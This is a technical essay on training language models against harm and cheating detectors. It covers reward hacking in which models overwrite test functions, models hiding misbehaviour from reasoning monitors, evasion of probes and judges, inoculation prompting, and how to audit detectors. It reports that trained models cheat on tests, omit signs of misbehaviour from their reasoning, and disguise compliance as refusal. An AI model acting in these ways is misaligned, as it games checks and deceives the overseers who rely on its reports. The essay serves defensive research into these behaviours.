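OpenAI's safe-completions reward scores only the final answer, while the Qwen Team's rewards treat unsafe reasoning just like an unsafe answer.

Judging the reasoning makes most sense when users can read it. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can use a draft in the reasoning just as well as one in the answer, even if the model goes on to refuse. This applies to every model with public weights, such as Qwen3-4B, because whoever runs the model can see all the text it generates. A developer who hides the reasoning, or shows only a filtered summary, has much less to gain from judging it.

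The main argument against judging the model's reasoning is that it helps people find misbehaviour only as long as training doesn't teach the model to clean up that reasoning. Google describes monitoring of reasoning as one of its most effective techniques. According to the company policy quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety report for that Google model, Google preserves this monitoring by avoiding training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Instead, it uses what they find to repair its training environments.

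A detector that reads a model's reasoning can end up rewarding the model for not mentioning danger. Suppose a model sometimes gives a harmful answer after reasoning that calls the request dangerous, and sometimes gives the same answer after reasoning that never mentions the danger. A detector that reads only the answer catches 60% of both. If it also reads the reasoning, it catches 95% of the cases that mention the danger and still 60% of those that don't. With a penalty of λ = 2 for each flagged answer, the model loses 1.9 on average when it mentions the danger and 1.2 when it doesn't. The detector catches more harm, but the model's average reward is 0.7 higher when it leaves the danger unmentioned, although the answers are identical.

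Judging the reasoning can also penalise useful thought. To answer a question about household poisons safely, a model may need to work out what a malicious reader could do with each detail. Guard models that react to alarming phrases could well flag this reasoning.

Giving a detector more text does not always make it more accurate. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model monitored another in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. A plausible justification may have persuaded the monitor, but OpenAI has not explained the difference or published the number of cases. In other tests that Exame mentions, seeing the reasoning helped monitors find problems. All of these tests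 concerned monitoring rather than training.

### Google's accidental penalty

An accident in Google's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon, which *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* introduces (Dragan and Popa, 2026), provides more direct evidence. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalised behaviour was reward hacking, not harmful output.

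*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that indicate hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

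These figures are more worrying together than separately. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would have increased from 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then reflect the model using fewer telltale words rather than taking fewer shortcuts openly. A developer who searched the reasoning for those words would have concluded that the penalty was working.

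In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. Google therefore attributes the decline to direct pressure on the reasoning. This is one small run with one comparison, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. The direction agrees with an earlier finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that penalising reward hacking through a monitor of the reasoning can fail to stop the hacking and lead the model to hide it.

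### Penalising answers can also change the reasoning

Keeping the reasoning out of the detector's input reduces the pressure towards obscured reasoning but may not remove it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* cites work by Drori and colleagues (2026) suggesting that monitors that read only a model's output can also lead to obscured reasoning.

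Penalising only the answer could still change the reasoning in at least two ways. Under GRPO, the answer and the reasoning before it share one advantage, so a penalty for the answer makes both less likely. If open reasoning tends to lead to more blatantly harmful answers than silent reasoning does, the detector will flag those answers more often, and open reasoning will become rarer even though the detector never reads it. The same weights also produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to avoid certain words in its answers may avoid them in its reasoning too.

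A developer can block the first route by computing a separate advantage for the harm penalty and applying it only to the answer's tokens, but the second route would remain.

Reasoning can also omit misbehaviour when nobody penalises it. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained open models on programming problems whose tests could be cheated. The reward gave 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for the correct reasoning format. In one series of runs, the prompts described the possible cheats and asked the models not to use them, but all the models learned to cheat under most settings. Some tried to solve the problem in their reasoning, then submitted a cheat without mentioning it there.

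In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, cheating that the reasoning did not reveal was more frequent with a KL penalty of β = 0.02 than with none. This complicates the advice to use a strong KL penalty against evasion. Golechha and colleagues hypothesise that the KL penalty keeps the reasoning close to the reference model's honest attempts while the much shorter answer changes. They studied cheating on tests rather than harm. Still, a developer who finds silent misbehaviour after training needs a comparison run without the detector penalty to tell whether the detector caused it.

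### What penalising and dropping do to a group

Suppose the policy samples eight answers to a programming problem, and the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise. One answer is correct, four are wrong, and three pass by tampering with the tests. The detector flags two of the three cheats. The table shows the GRPO advantages under several treatments of the flagged answers, and the last column gives the sum of the advantages of all three cheats.

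| Treatment of flagged answers | Correct | Cheat, missed | Cheat, flagged | Wrong | Sum for cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +3.00 |
| Dropped from the group | +1.41 | +1.41 | none | −0.71 | +1.41 |
| Reward set to 0, no update | +1.73 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Penalty of 1 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Penalty of 2 | +1.41 | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |

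Dropping flagged answers removes their influence on training but does nothing to discourage cheating, so the cheat that the detector missed still makes cheating more likely. A penalty equal to the task reward gives a flagged cheat the same reward as a wrong answer, but here that penalty is too small to outweigh the missed cheat. With a penalty of 2, training discourages cheating overall.

If the detector wrongly flags a correct and honest answer, dropping the answer only wastes a good example, while a penalty of 2 trains the model to avoid answers like it.

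Dropping flagged answers also changes the incentive to refuse. In the earlier group of three insulting answers and one refusal, the penalty reinforced the refusal. If the software drops the three flagged answers instead, the refusal has nothing to be compared with, so the group produces no update. The model therefore doesn't learn from this group to refuse or to stop insulting people.

*Drop the Act* (2026) uses the treatment in the table's third row. The behaviour it targets is performative reasoning, meaning reasoning written largely for show. A probe on a frozen model judges each response, and a response stays in training only if its average score p̄ is below a threshold τ:

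r̃ = 1[p̄ < τ] · r

A = 1[p̄ < τ] · (r̃ − mean(r̃)) / std(r̃)

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A flagged response has no update of its own, but it lowers the group's average, which strengthens the update towards good unflagged responses.

A penalty can also be graded. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), again on tampering with tests, measures how strongly a model's activations point in a direction associated with hacking. It subtracts

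pᵢ = α · max(zᵢ, 0)

where zᵢ is positive for answers with above-average scores and α sets the strength. Answers below the average get no bonus, because a bonus would encourage the model to suppress the score itself. For a harm penalty, this design would need a threshold as well, since some answers score above the average even when all of them are harmless.

### The benchmark on Qwen3-4B

In December 2025, researchers compared penalising flagged answers with dropping them on the same task. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode, without written reasoning. In the prompt, they told the model that a function called `run_tests()` would check its solution, but not that it could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name.

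The starting model cheated, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without an intervention, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models cheated 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, they solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the tests. The models used many methods, such as writing a test function that returned immediately or one that printed results without checking them.

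The researchers ran each intervention with three random seeds and set the penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution. With a detector that was always right, the penalty kept cheating at about 0%, the same as in the starting model, while dropping the flagged answers left it at 0.9%. Both methods produced models that were better at programming than those trained in an environment without the loophole. This result surprised the researchers and remains unexplained.

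The small amount of reward hacking that remained when flagged answers were dropped came from related behaviour. The detector flagged only answers that failed the real tests, so correct answers that also replaced the test function stayed in training and became more common. A harm penalty could have the same problem if, for example, the detector removed answers with explicit threats but left in those with a menacing tone, and that tone made threats more likely.

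To imitate weaker detectors, the researchers flipped 10% or 30% of the correct verdicts at random. At both accuracies, 90% and 70%, penalising flagged answers suppressed cheating better than dropping them, but reduced coding performance more. With the 90% accurate detector, the model learned to cheat in one of the three penalised runs, and the average cheating rate was 15%.

The size of the penalty helps explain that failure. A passing answer earned 3.5 points, 3 of them for correctness and 0.5 for format. With a penalty of 3 and a catch rate of 90%, cheating earned

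3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

on average, more than the 0.5 for an unflagged wrong answer. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns 0.5 + 3p, minus 0.3 for false alarms, so cheating pays better whenever p is below 20%. The starting model solved about 20% of the training problems, so on many of them the penalty was too weak. The researchers suggest a penalty of 4, which would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.1. Honest attempts would then pay better even if they never succeeded, although each false alarm would also cost more.

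*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* later found that adding easier problems can reduce cheating. The same calculation may help explain this, since a higher success rate makes honest attempts worth more.

The probe was a detector that used the starting model's activations and had learned from examples of cheating on the same kind of task. It was right only about 80% of the time during training, but using it as a penalty reduced cheating to 0%, with at most three cheats in any run out of about 51,000 sampled answers. It did better than the more accurate 90% detector, perhaps because it reacted to early signs of cheating. When the researchers used the same probe to drop answers instead, the model learned to cheat in one run.

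The language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was right in 67% of cases before training but only about half the time during it. It still caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheats, so most of its errors were false alarms. Penalising the answers it flagged gave some protection against learning to cheat, but two of the three runs that dropped those answers learned to cheat. With either method, the models learned much less programming than with the probe or the perfect detector.

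Dropping flagged answers can make cheating spread if the judge flags too many, as happened in one of the failed runs. The policy's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, where the judge was less accurate, and the judge then flagged nearly everything, including honest answers. The few cheating answers it missed made up most of what was left, so they dominated the updates and cheating spread within a few steps. A developer who drops flagged answers should therefore track how many remain and stop the run if the number collapses.

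Across all detectors, dropping flagged answers preserved 2.3 percentage points more coding performance than penalising them at the same accuracy (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). But cheating rose above 20% in four of the runs that dropped flagged answers and in only one that penalised them.

Results varied too much between seeds for finer comparisons to be reliable. Most runs ended either with no cheating or with a rate between 40% and 60%, so an average of 15% doesn't describe any of them. The only penalised run that learned to cheat used the 90% accurate detector, although cheating had a higher expected reward under the 70% accurate one. With three runs per setting, this difference can easily be due to chance.

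### Ten seeds and longer training

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* returned to the same task in November 2026, with ten seeds and 400 steps instead of 200, and got less favourable results. Simple penalties from a probe or a judge failed to stop cheating in most runs. The judge's penalty left models only slightly better at programming than the starting model, and the probe's penalty left them slightly worse. Simulated detectors, whose random errors a policy can't exploit, did as well or better at similar accuracies.

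The difference in the probes' training data probably explains much of the contradiction. The successful probe of December 2025 was trained on cheats that used the same loophole, while the simple probe of 2026 was trained on other datasets. When the later experiments trained a probe on cheats from three unprotected runs, it suppressed cheating again, both in repeats of those runs and on seven new seeds. On the new seeds, however, the policy's activations shifted in ways that lowered the probe's scores about as much as with the simple probe, so the models were learning to evade it even though cheating had not broken out. These results favour training a harm penalty's detector on harmful answers from the policy itself, but they don't guarantee that the protection will last.

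Under the judge's penalty, the share of cheats followed by an explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Cheats with these features were slightly more likely to pass as honest. A developer could remove comments and explanations before passing code to a judge. This doesn't work for harmful prose, where the explanation may itself be the harmful part. But a developer can check whether adding a disclaimer or an educational framing to the same instructions changes the detector's verdict.

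A penalty works well when an exact check exists. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for reward hacking, the model can cheat only by editing files, so the software catches every case by comparing the files before and after. A flat penalty kept cheating near zero throughout training, and the model still learned the task. Increasing the penalty also reduced cheating on other programming tests, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on another. Harmful text can't be checked this exactly, so these results are an upper limit on what a penalty based on a guard model can achieve.

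### Permitting the behaviour during training

The third option changes the prompt instead of the reward. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes it when the model is deployed. The idea is that a model that learns to cheat because its prompt allows it is less likely to learn to cheat in general.

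Much of the interest in this method comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). The researchers trained a model in programming environments from Anthropic's production training, where it learned to cheat on tests. It then also misbehaved on unrelated tasks, for instance by attempting sabotage. Penalties from a preference model or a dedicated classifier could prevent this wider misbehaviour by stopping the model from learning to cheat. When instructions framed cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the misbehaviour largely did not spread to other tasks.

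The amount of misbehaviour to prevent varies between models. When Golechha and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models, the models learned to cheat reliably, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but its average rate of misbehaviour across all the tests was 12.8%.

The Qwen3-4B benchmark used a harder test by checking whether the model stops cheating once the instruction is removed. Inoculation gave only modest protection. Some runs ended with little cheating, but in others the model learned to cheat almost completely. The most protective prompt stated that passing the tests was the model's only goal and described the loophole, but it also caused the largest loss of coding performance. *Countdown-Code* likewise found that a penalty preserved task performance better than inoculation did.

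A developer can screen candidate instructions before training by measuring how strongly each one brings out the unwanted behaviour in the starting model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that instructions that bring it out more strongly tend to protect better against it after training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 across four settings. In a sycophancy experiment, every instruction that worked increased sycophancy in the starting model, but three that increased it a lot didn't work well.

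The main objection for harmful output is that the model can still produce it. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025) trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models rarely misbehaved without a system prompt, but they did so readily when given the prompt "You are evil", and even "You write secure code" brought some of the misbehaviour back.

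*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) measured the same weakness in models inoculated with an invented word for a quarantined environment. On questions similar to those in training, the misbehaviour rate was 21% with the default prompt, 51% when the prompt mentioned quarantine, and 38% when it mentioned a sandbox. Negating the original instruction often did not stop the behaviour.

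This weakness matters less for cheating on tests, since few users want code that cheats. But some users search for prompts that produce weapon instructions or abuse, and an inoculated model may respond to many related ones. Filtering prompts by their wording would not reliably prevent this. In experiments with Qwen2.5 models, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity in the model's internal activations was a better predictor of which prompts would revive a behaviour than similarity in wording or meaning.

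## Testing the detector before, during and after training

A developer chooses a detector by testing it on existing answers, but training then changes the answers the model gives. Testing therefore has to continue during training, and people have to read some of the answers the detector doesn't flag. In November 2026, Lee, Moon and colleagues set out a procedure for this in *Jev-as-a-Reward* and tried it on harmful output, which most studies of detector evasion leave out.

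The procedure has four stages: fix the detector's question and threshold, test it on labelled answers, measure what it misses while a policy trains against it, and have people audit a sample. The main detector was Jev, a commercial judge that returns only a probability in answer to a fixed yes/no question.

### Before training

Lee and colleagues asked Jev whether an answer meaningfully helps cause harm, and told it to ignore any assurances of safety in the answer itself. If Jev's probability of harm is p, its confidence is

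c = max(p, 1 − p)

The confidence threshold was set at 0.93, the lowest value at which at least 95% of confident verdicts on 100 labelled answers were correct. Jev therefore confidently passes an answer if p is below 0.07 and confidently flags it if p is 0.93 or more. A developer can send the answers in between to a stronger, more expensive judge. A harmful answer with p = 0.02 passes without reaching that judge, so confident misses like this are the errors to worry about.

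A hundred answers is a small sample for choosing settings. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Lee and colleagues left their 100 answers out of all later tests, so the tuning could not inflate the results.

In the offline test, Jev classified 1,609 other answers, of which people had labelled 267 harmful. It confidently passed 30 of the harmful answers (11.2%) and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones. These 30 errors show the developer where a policy's harmful output could go undetected. Jev made many more errors among its uncertain verdicts, since its F1 on this set was only 77 out of 100.

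Two open guard models had much the same weakness. With their thresholds set so that they were uncertain equally often, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 10.9% of the harmful answers and WildGuard 12.4%. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev missed, and WildGuard missed 16. If the errors were independent, each model would have shared about three misses with Jev. Raising Jev's threshold to 0.99 cut its confident misses to 1.9% but raised the share of answers needing a stronger judge from 19% to 63%.

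These test answers did not come from the policies in training, so a developer should add some answers from those policies. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% of what one training run generates, to predict which weakness of a mathematics judge a policy would exploit first.

### The share and the amount of missed harm

During training, two numbers describe the harm that a detector passes. Both have the same numerator:

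passed share = harmful answers passed / all harmful answers

passed amount = harmful answers passed / all answers

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers to harmful prompts. The table shows the start of training and two ways it could end.

| | Harmful | Passed | Passed share | Passed amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 30 | 10% | 3.0% |
| End, less missed harm | 50 | 20 | 40% | 2.0% |
| End, evasion | 50 | 45 | 90% | 4.5% |

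In the second row, the share quadruples even though the policy produces less undetected harm than before. Training has reduced detected harm faster than undetected harm, which Lee and colleagues call concentration. A falling catch rate is therefore not enough to diagnose evasion.

In the third row, the policy produces more undetected harm than at the start, even though total harm has dropped by five sixths. A developer who looked only at a benchmark would see a large improvement and keep the reward.

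### What happened during training

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps. The prompts were 40% harmful, 30% borderline and 30% ordinary instructions. The basic reward was 1 minus the probability of harm for harmful prompts, and 1 minus Jev's probability that the model had refused for the rest. A second version added a helpfulness score on the borderline and ordinary prompts. A third version replaced the probability of harm with a yes/no verdict, using a threshold of 0.5.

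Harm was measured with Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, neither of which was used in the reward. The test compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299, using the 95% interval for the change in the amount of harm that got past the detector. A run passed if the interval was entirely below zero and counted as evasion if it was entirely above. All other runs went to the human audit.

The table shows results from the Llama runs per 1,000 answers to harmful prompts. An answer counts as unsafe if Qwen3Guard labels it "unsafe", and as "passed" if Jev passed it with confidence.

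| Reward on harmful prompts | Harmful | Passed | Passed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 103 → 30 | 14.8 → 5.4 | 14% → 18% |
| Probability, run 2 | 139 → 40 | 17.4 → 13.0 | 13% → 32% |
| Probability, with helpfulness elsewhere, run 1 | 77 → 30 | 12.5 → 4.7 | 16% → 15% |
| Probability, with helpfulness elsewhere, run 2 | 132 → 17 | 14.3 → 4.7 | 11% → 28% |
| Yes/no verdict, run 1 | 171 → 165 | 24.1 → 39.3 | 14% → 24% |
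| Yes/no verdict, run 2 | 195 → 124 | 20.0 → 37.4 | 10% → 30% |

Eleven runs, across both models and several training settings, used Jev's probability as the reward. The passed amount fell in all 11 by Qwen3Guard's standard, and the interval excluded zero in seven. By gpt-oss's standard, it fell in ten. Both runs with a yes/no reward met the criterion for evasion, even though they used the same judge and total harm fell in both.

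This is the most direct evidence so far on whether to use a probability or a verdict, and it favours the probability. This is probably because a verdict gives answers with p = 0.40 and p = 0.02 the same reward, so the policy isn't rewarded for moving from the first towards the second. On harmful prompts, 92% of groups had eight identical rewards under the verdict, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability. A penalty that starts only above a threshold also treats all answers below it alike. Developers who use such a penalty to avoid amplifying trivial differences should watch the passed amount closely.

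The yes/no comparison covers two runs of one model. Lee and colleagues fixed only the threshold rule in advance and drew the other criteria from the study itself. In a later breakdown by topic, the passed amount rose significantly only on medical prompts (by 5.2 percentage points) and mental-health prompts (by 6.7 points). Scoring with the gpt-oss judge did not confirm these increases, but they are a good reason to track each topic separately.

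When WildGuard replaced Jev in the reward, the two measuring judges gave different results. The passed amount stayed flat at about 0.2% when measured by Qwen3Guard, but rose in both runs when measured by gpt-oss, significantly in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). Most of the answers behind the rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe. Nobody audited them by hand, so the evidence for evasion comes from gpt-oss and a separate benchmark, StrongREJECT, where the trained models scored as more harmful than the original.

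### What people found

For the audit, two people labelled 200 answers from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. Jev had passed 60 of these with confidence, while Qwen3Guard had labelled them unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for eight of the 60 (13.3%), including two of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labelled unsafe. Qwen3Guard therefore overstated the amount of missed harm seven- to ninefold, although it may still have correctly shown the direction of change.

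Two more harmful answers turned up among the 83 non-refusals that both judges had passed, so comparing the judges' verdicts could not have revealed them.

That makes ten confident misses by human standards. A stronger judge would hardly have helped, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten, the same one. But the two annotators agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), and did not both call any of the ten harmful. The misses therefore partly reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful, and a developer would have to settle the rules before retraining anything.

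The audit covered only the end of training, so it cannot show whether missed harm rose or fell during training. It also left out two of the four probability runs whose measurements were inconclusive.

### Safety, over-refusal and helpfulness

The table gives results for the final saved models, with two runs per reward. HarmBench measures how often harmful requests succeed. The last column is the share of comparisons on ordinary instructions in which gpt-oss rated the trained model's answer above the original model's.

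| Model and reward | HarmBench | XSTest refusals | OR-Bench-Hard refusals | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7% | 8.0% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama, probability | 4.0 / 15.3% | 6.0 / 7.2% | 25.6 / 15.7% | 22.7 / 34.1% |
| Llama, with helpfulness | 1.7 / 3.3% | 6.8 / 8.0% | 42.8 / 22.9% | 59.4 / 53.2% |
| Llama, yes/no | 16.3 / 16.7% | 4.8 / 2.8% | 9.0 / 24.0% | 27.5 / 33.9% |
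| Qwen, original | 24.0% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Qwen, probability | 5.3 / 4.7% | 10.0 / 20.8% | 47.8 / 76.9% | 16.8 / 19.7% |
| Qwen, with helpfulness | 2.7 / 11.7% | 24.4 / 10.4% | 70.2 / 26.6% | 44.1 / 46.5% |

Without the helpfulness score, any answer to an ordinary prompt earned full reward as long as it wasn't a refusal. The Llama models' answers to ordinary instructions shrank from an average of 444 tokens to 183 and 283, and got worse. Adding the score fixed the problem for Llama and mostly fixed it for Qwen.

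Over-refusal remains unsolved. The two Qwen runs with helpfulness refused 70.2% and 26.6% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, though they differed only in the random seed. Results also varied within a run. One Llama run with the plain probability reward had a HarmBench rate of 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300, so a developer who kept only the last version would have had a much worse model. Lee and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained small add-on weights rather than the full network, so larger models may behave differently.

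### Over-optimisation curves

Training against one judge and measuring with a better one predates harm penalties of this kind. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained policies against the smaller models. Scores from the smaller models kept climbing while scores from the large model rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call over-optimisation.

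The large model's score, G, followed a simple curve:

G = d(a − b·ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). The true score falls back to its starting value at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, chosen only for illustration, the true score peaks at a KL divergence of 20 and returns to its starting value at 148.

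Larger reward models had a smaller b, which moves the peak further out. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, since it kept the policy closer to its start but did not improve the true score at a given distance. This is compatible with the lie-detector experiments, where a strong KL penalty kept policies honest by keeping them close to an honest model. A later theoretical paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), treats the distance a policy moves and the amount of preference data as separate budgets.

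Stopping at the peak of the curve gains nothing in some runs, because accuracy never improves on the starting model. In Wang's experiments with judges of mathematics answers, a judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 57% of a small policy's answers to held-out problems before training and 91% after, but accuracy on those problems never rose above its starting value. Accuracy on the training samples did rise for a while, mostly because the policy's random samples became more like the answer that was already its most probable. Developers should therefore measure progress on held-out prompts, with the same sampling settings every time.

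### Held-out detectors and shared blind spots

A held-out detector reveals evasion only where its errors differ from those of the detector used in the reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models that were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. After policies were trained against one of these models, its scores differed more from those of the others, especially the ones that had been pretrained separately. Models that shared its pretraining overrated the same outputs. An evaluator trained on the same preference data also showed less damage than a general language model that had never seen the data.

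Agreement between judges cannot prove that they are right, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) argue in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. If the true quality of some answers were higher and every judge's error on them were lower by the same amount, all the scores would be the same. The scores alone therefore can't distinguish good answers from answers that all the judges overrate. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as human labels or an exact check.

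If the reward uses a guard model, a good held-out detector would have a different base model, different training data and preferably a different design. In the WildGuard runs, Qwen3Guard, another guard model, detected no change, while gpt-oss, a general reasoning model, detected the new kind of answer. Testing with gpt-oss alone would not have shown that the two models gave different results.

A held-out detector can also become less reliable if it is used repeatedly to choose between models. Afrin and Shihab show that the top score among K candidates overstates that candidate's quality by up to √(2v·ln K) on average, where v bounds the variance of the error under their assumptions. The same reasoning applies to choosing the best of K saved models. If the measured harm rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 30 versions can look about 1.3 points better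 than it is. The final estimate should come from a detector or human sample that was not used to make the choice.

### How many answers people should read

If a share q of answers is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on q of about 3/n. An audit that finds no harm in 200 answers is therefore still compatible with a harm rate of 1.5%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% requires a sample of about 3,000 answers, all harmless. These figures assume that readers recognise every harmful answer. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles.

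An audit is more informative if it samples only the answers that could be harmful. In the audit by Lee and colleagues, 94.5% of the answers that both judges passed were refusals, so a random sample of 200 would have included only about 11 non-refusals. Reading 200 non-refusals and finding no harm would put an upper limit of 1.5% on the harm rate among non-refusals. Since they make up 5.5% of the passed answers, the limit for all passed answers would be 0.08% if the refusals are harmless. The sorting has to consider the whole answer, though. Otherwise, the WildGuard policies' answers that opened with a refusal and then complied would have been classed as refusals and left unread.

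Human labels can also correct a detector's count. With catch rate c, false-alarm rate f and flagged share F, the true harm rate is

h = (F − f) / (c − f)

If the detector flags 5% of all answers, catches 90% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, then 2.3% of answers are harmful. If training has lowered the catch rate to 30% and the false-positive rate is unchanged, the same 5% flag rate means that 7.4% are harmful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate the catch rate and the false-positive rate from a human-labelled set, and recommends reporting confidence intervals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using error rates measured on one model for another without justification. The policy before training and the policy after it count as two models here, so each needs its own human-labelled set.

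### Retraining the detector

When an audit finds new misses, developers can add them to the detector's training data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this kind of retraining with small general-purpose reward models. In each round they collected new comparisons on the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model and trained a policy against it.

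Keeping the data from all rounds worked better than using only the newest data or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often did not recover. Most of the benefit came within three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four.

The curve from Gao and colleagues had predicted such diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds b·d·ln k to the true score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69·b·d, from two to three adds 0.41·b·d, and from three to four adds 0.29·b·d.

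For a harm penalty, this suggests adding harmful outputs that people have confirmed the detector missed to its training data, together with harmless answers on the same subjects so that the detector doesn't learn to flag the topic. The policy should then restart from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If the held-out detector labelled the new data, the two detectors would come to share errors, and the developer would need a new held-out detector.

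A later exploit can replace the first one to appear. In three of four runs in which Lyu and colleagues planted two exploits, the second took hold 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end of training. The judge accepted the second more often. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and a detector updated together may settle on a new hidden form of reward hacking. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, search for exploits in advance. They train one policy to exploit a frozen reward model while an auditor learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's activations.

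Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found persistent biases in five strong reward models, including towards length and overconfidence. They reduced the simpler biases without full retraining by adjusting the finished model with little labelled data, but this did not work well on others.

### Ensembles

Combining several detectors helps as far as their errors differ. For J judges whose errors have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, Afrin and Shihab give the effective number of independent judges as

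J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The misses shared by Jev and Llama Guard 3 imply a correlation of about 0.45 between their verdicts on harmful answers. Five judges with that correlation would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that above 2.2. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula is for continuous scores.

A developer could instead penalise an answer when at least one detector flags it. Jev and Llama Guard 3 together would still confidently miss 15 of the 267 harmful answers (5.6%), and a false alarm from either would penalise a harmless answer.

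Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models beat single ones, and that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately. When reward models were used to pick the best of many summaries, the picks of separately pretrained ensembles won 90% of comparisons with the starting policy's summaries, against 87.3% for ensembles that shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. But training still exploited errors that all members shared. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit on mathematics problems, where an ensemble made the reward smoother but accuracy still fell with long training while the reward kept rising.

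### When the detector changes

Suppliers update commercial judges, and developers replace open ones. After an update, Lee and colleagues repeat the offline test on every stored answer, check that the old threshold still meets the 95% rule, and measure missed harm again in runs that use the new version. A different detector has to go through all four stages.

The offline test of Jev's update covered 4,324 answers and cost 14 cents. The old and new versions agreed on 98.2% to 99.3% of verdicts, depending on the dataset, and the new version had 29 confident misses, compared with 30 for the old one. Choosing the threshold again would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two calibration answers, so it was kept at 0.93.

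A developer should list the harmful answers that only one version of the detector catches, because high overall agreement is not enough. On 1,609 answers, 99% agreement allows 16 changed verdicts, more than half the number of confident misses.

The detector should stay the same during a run. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) keeps the judge's prompt and thresholds fixed throughout training and evaluation so that a change in the results comes from the model and not the judge. If an update is unavoidable, the developer has to rescore the earlier answers with the new version before comparing them with later ones.

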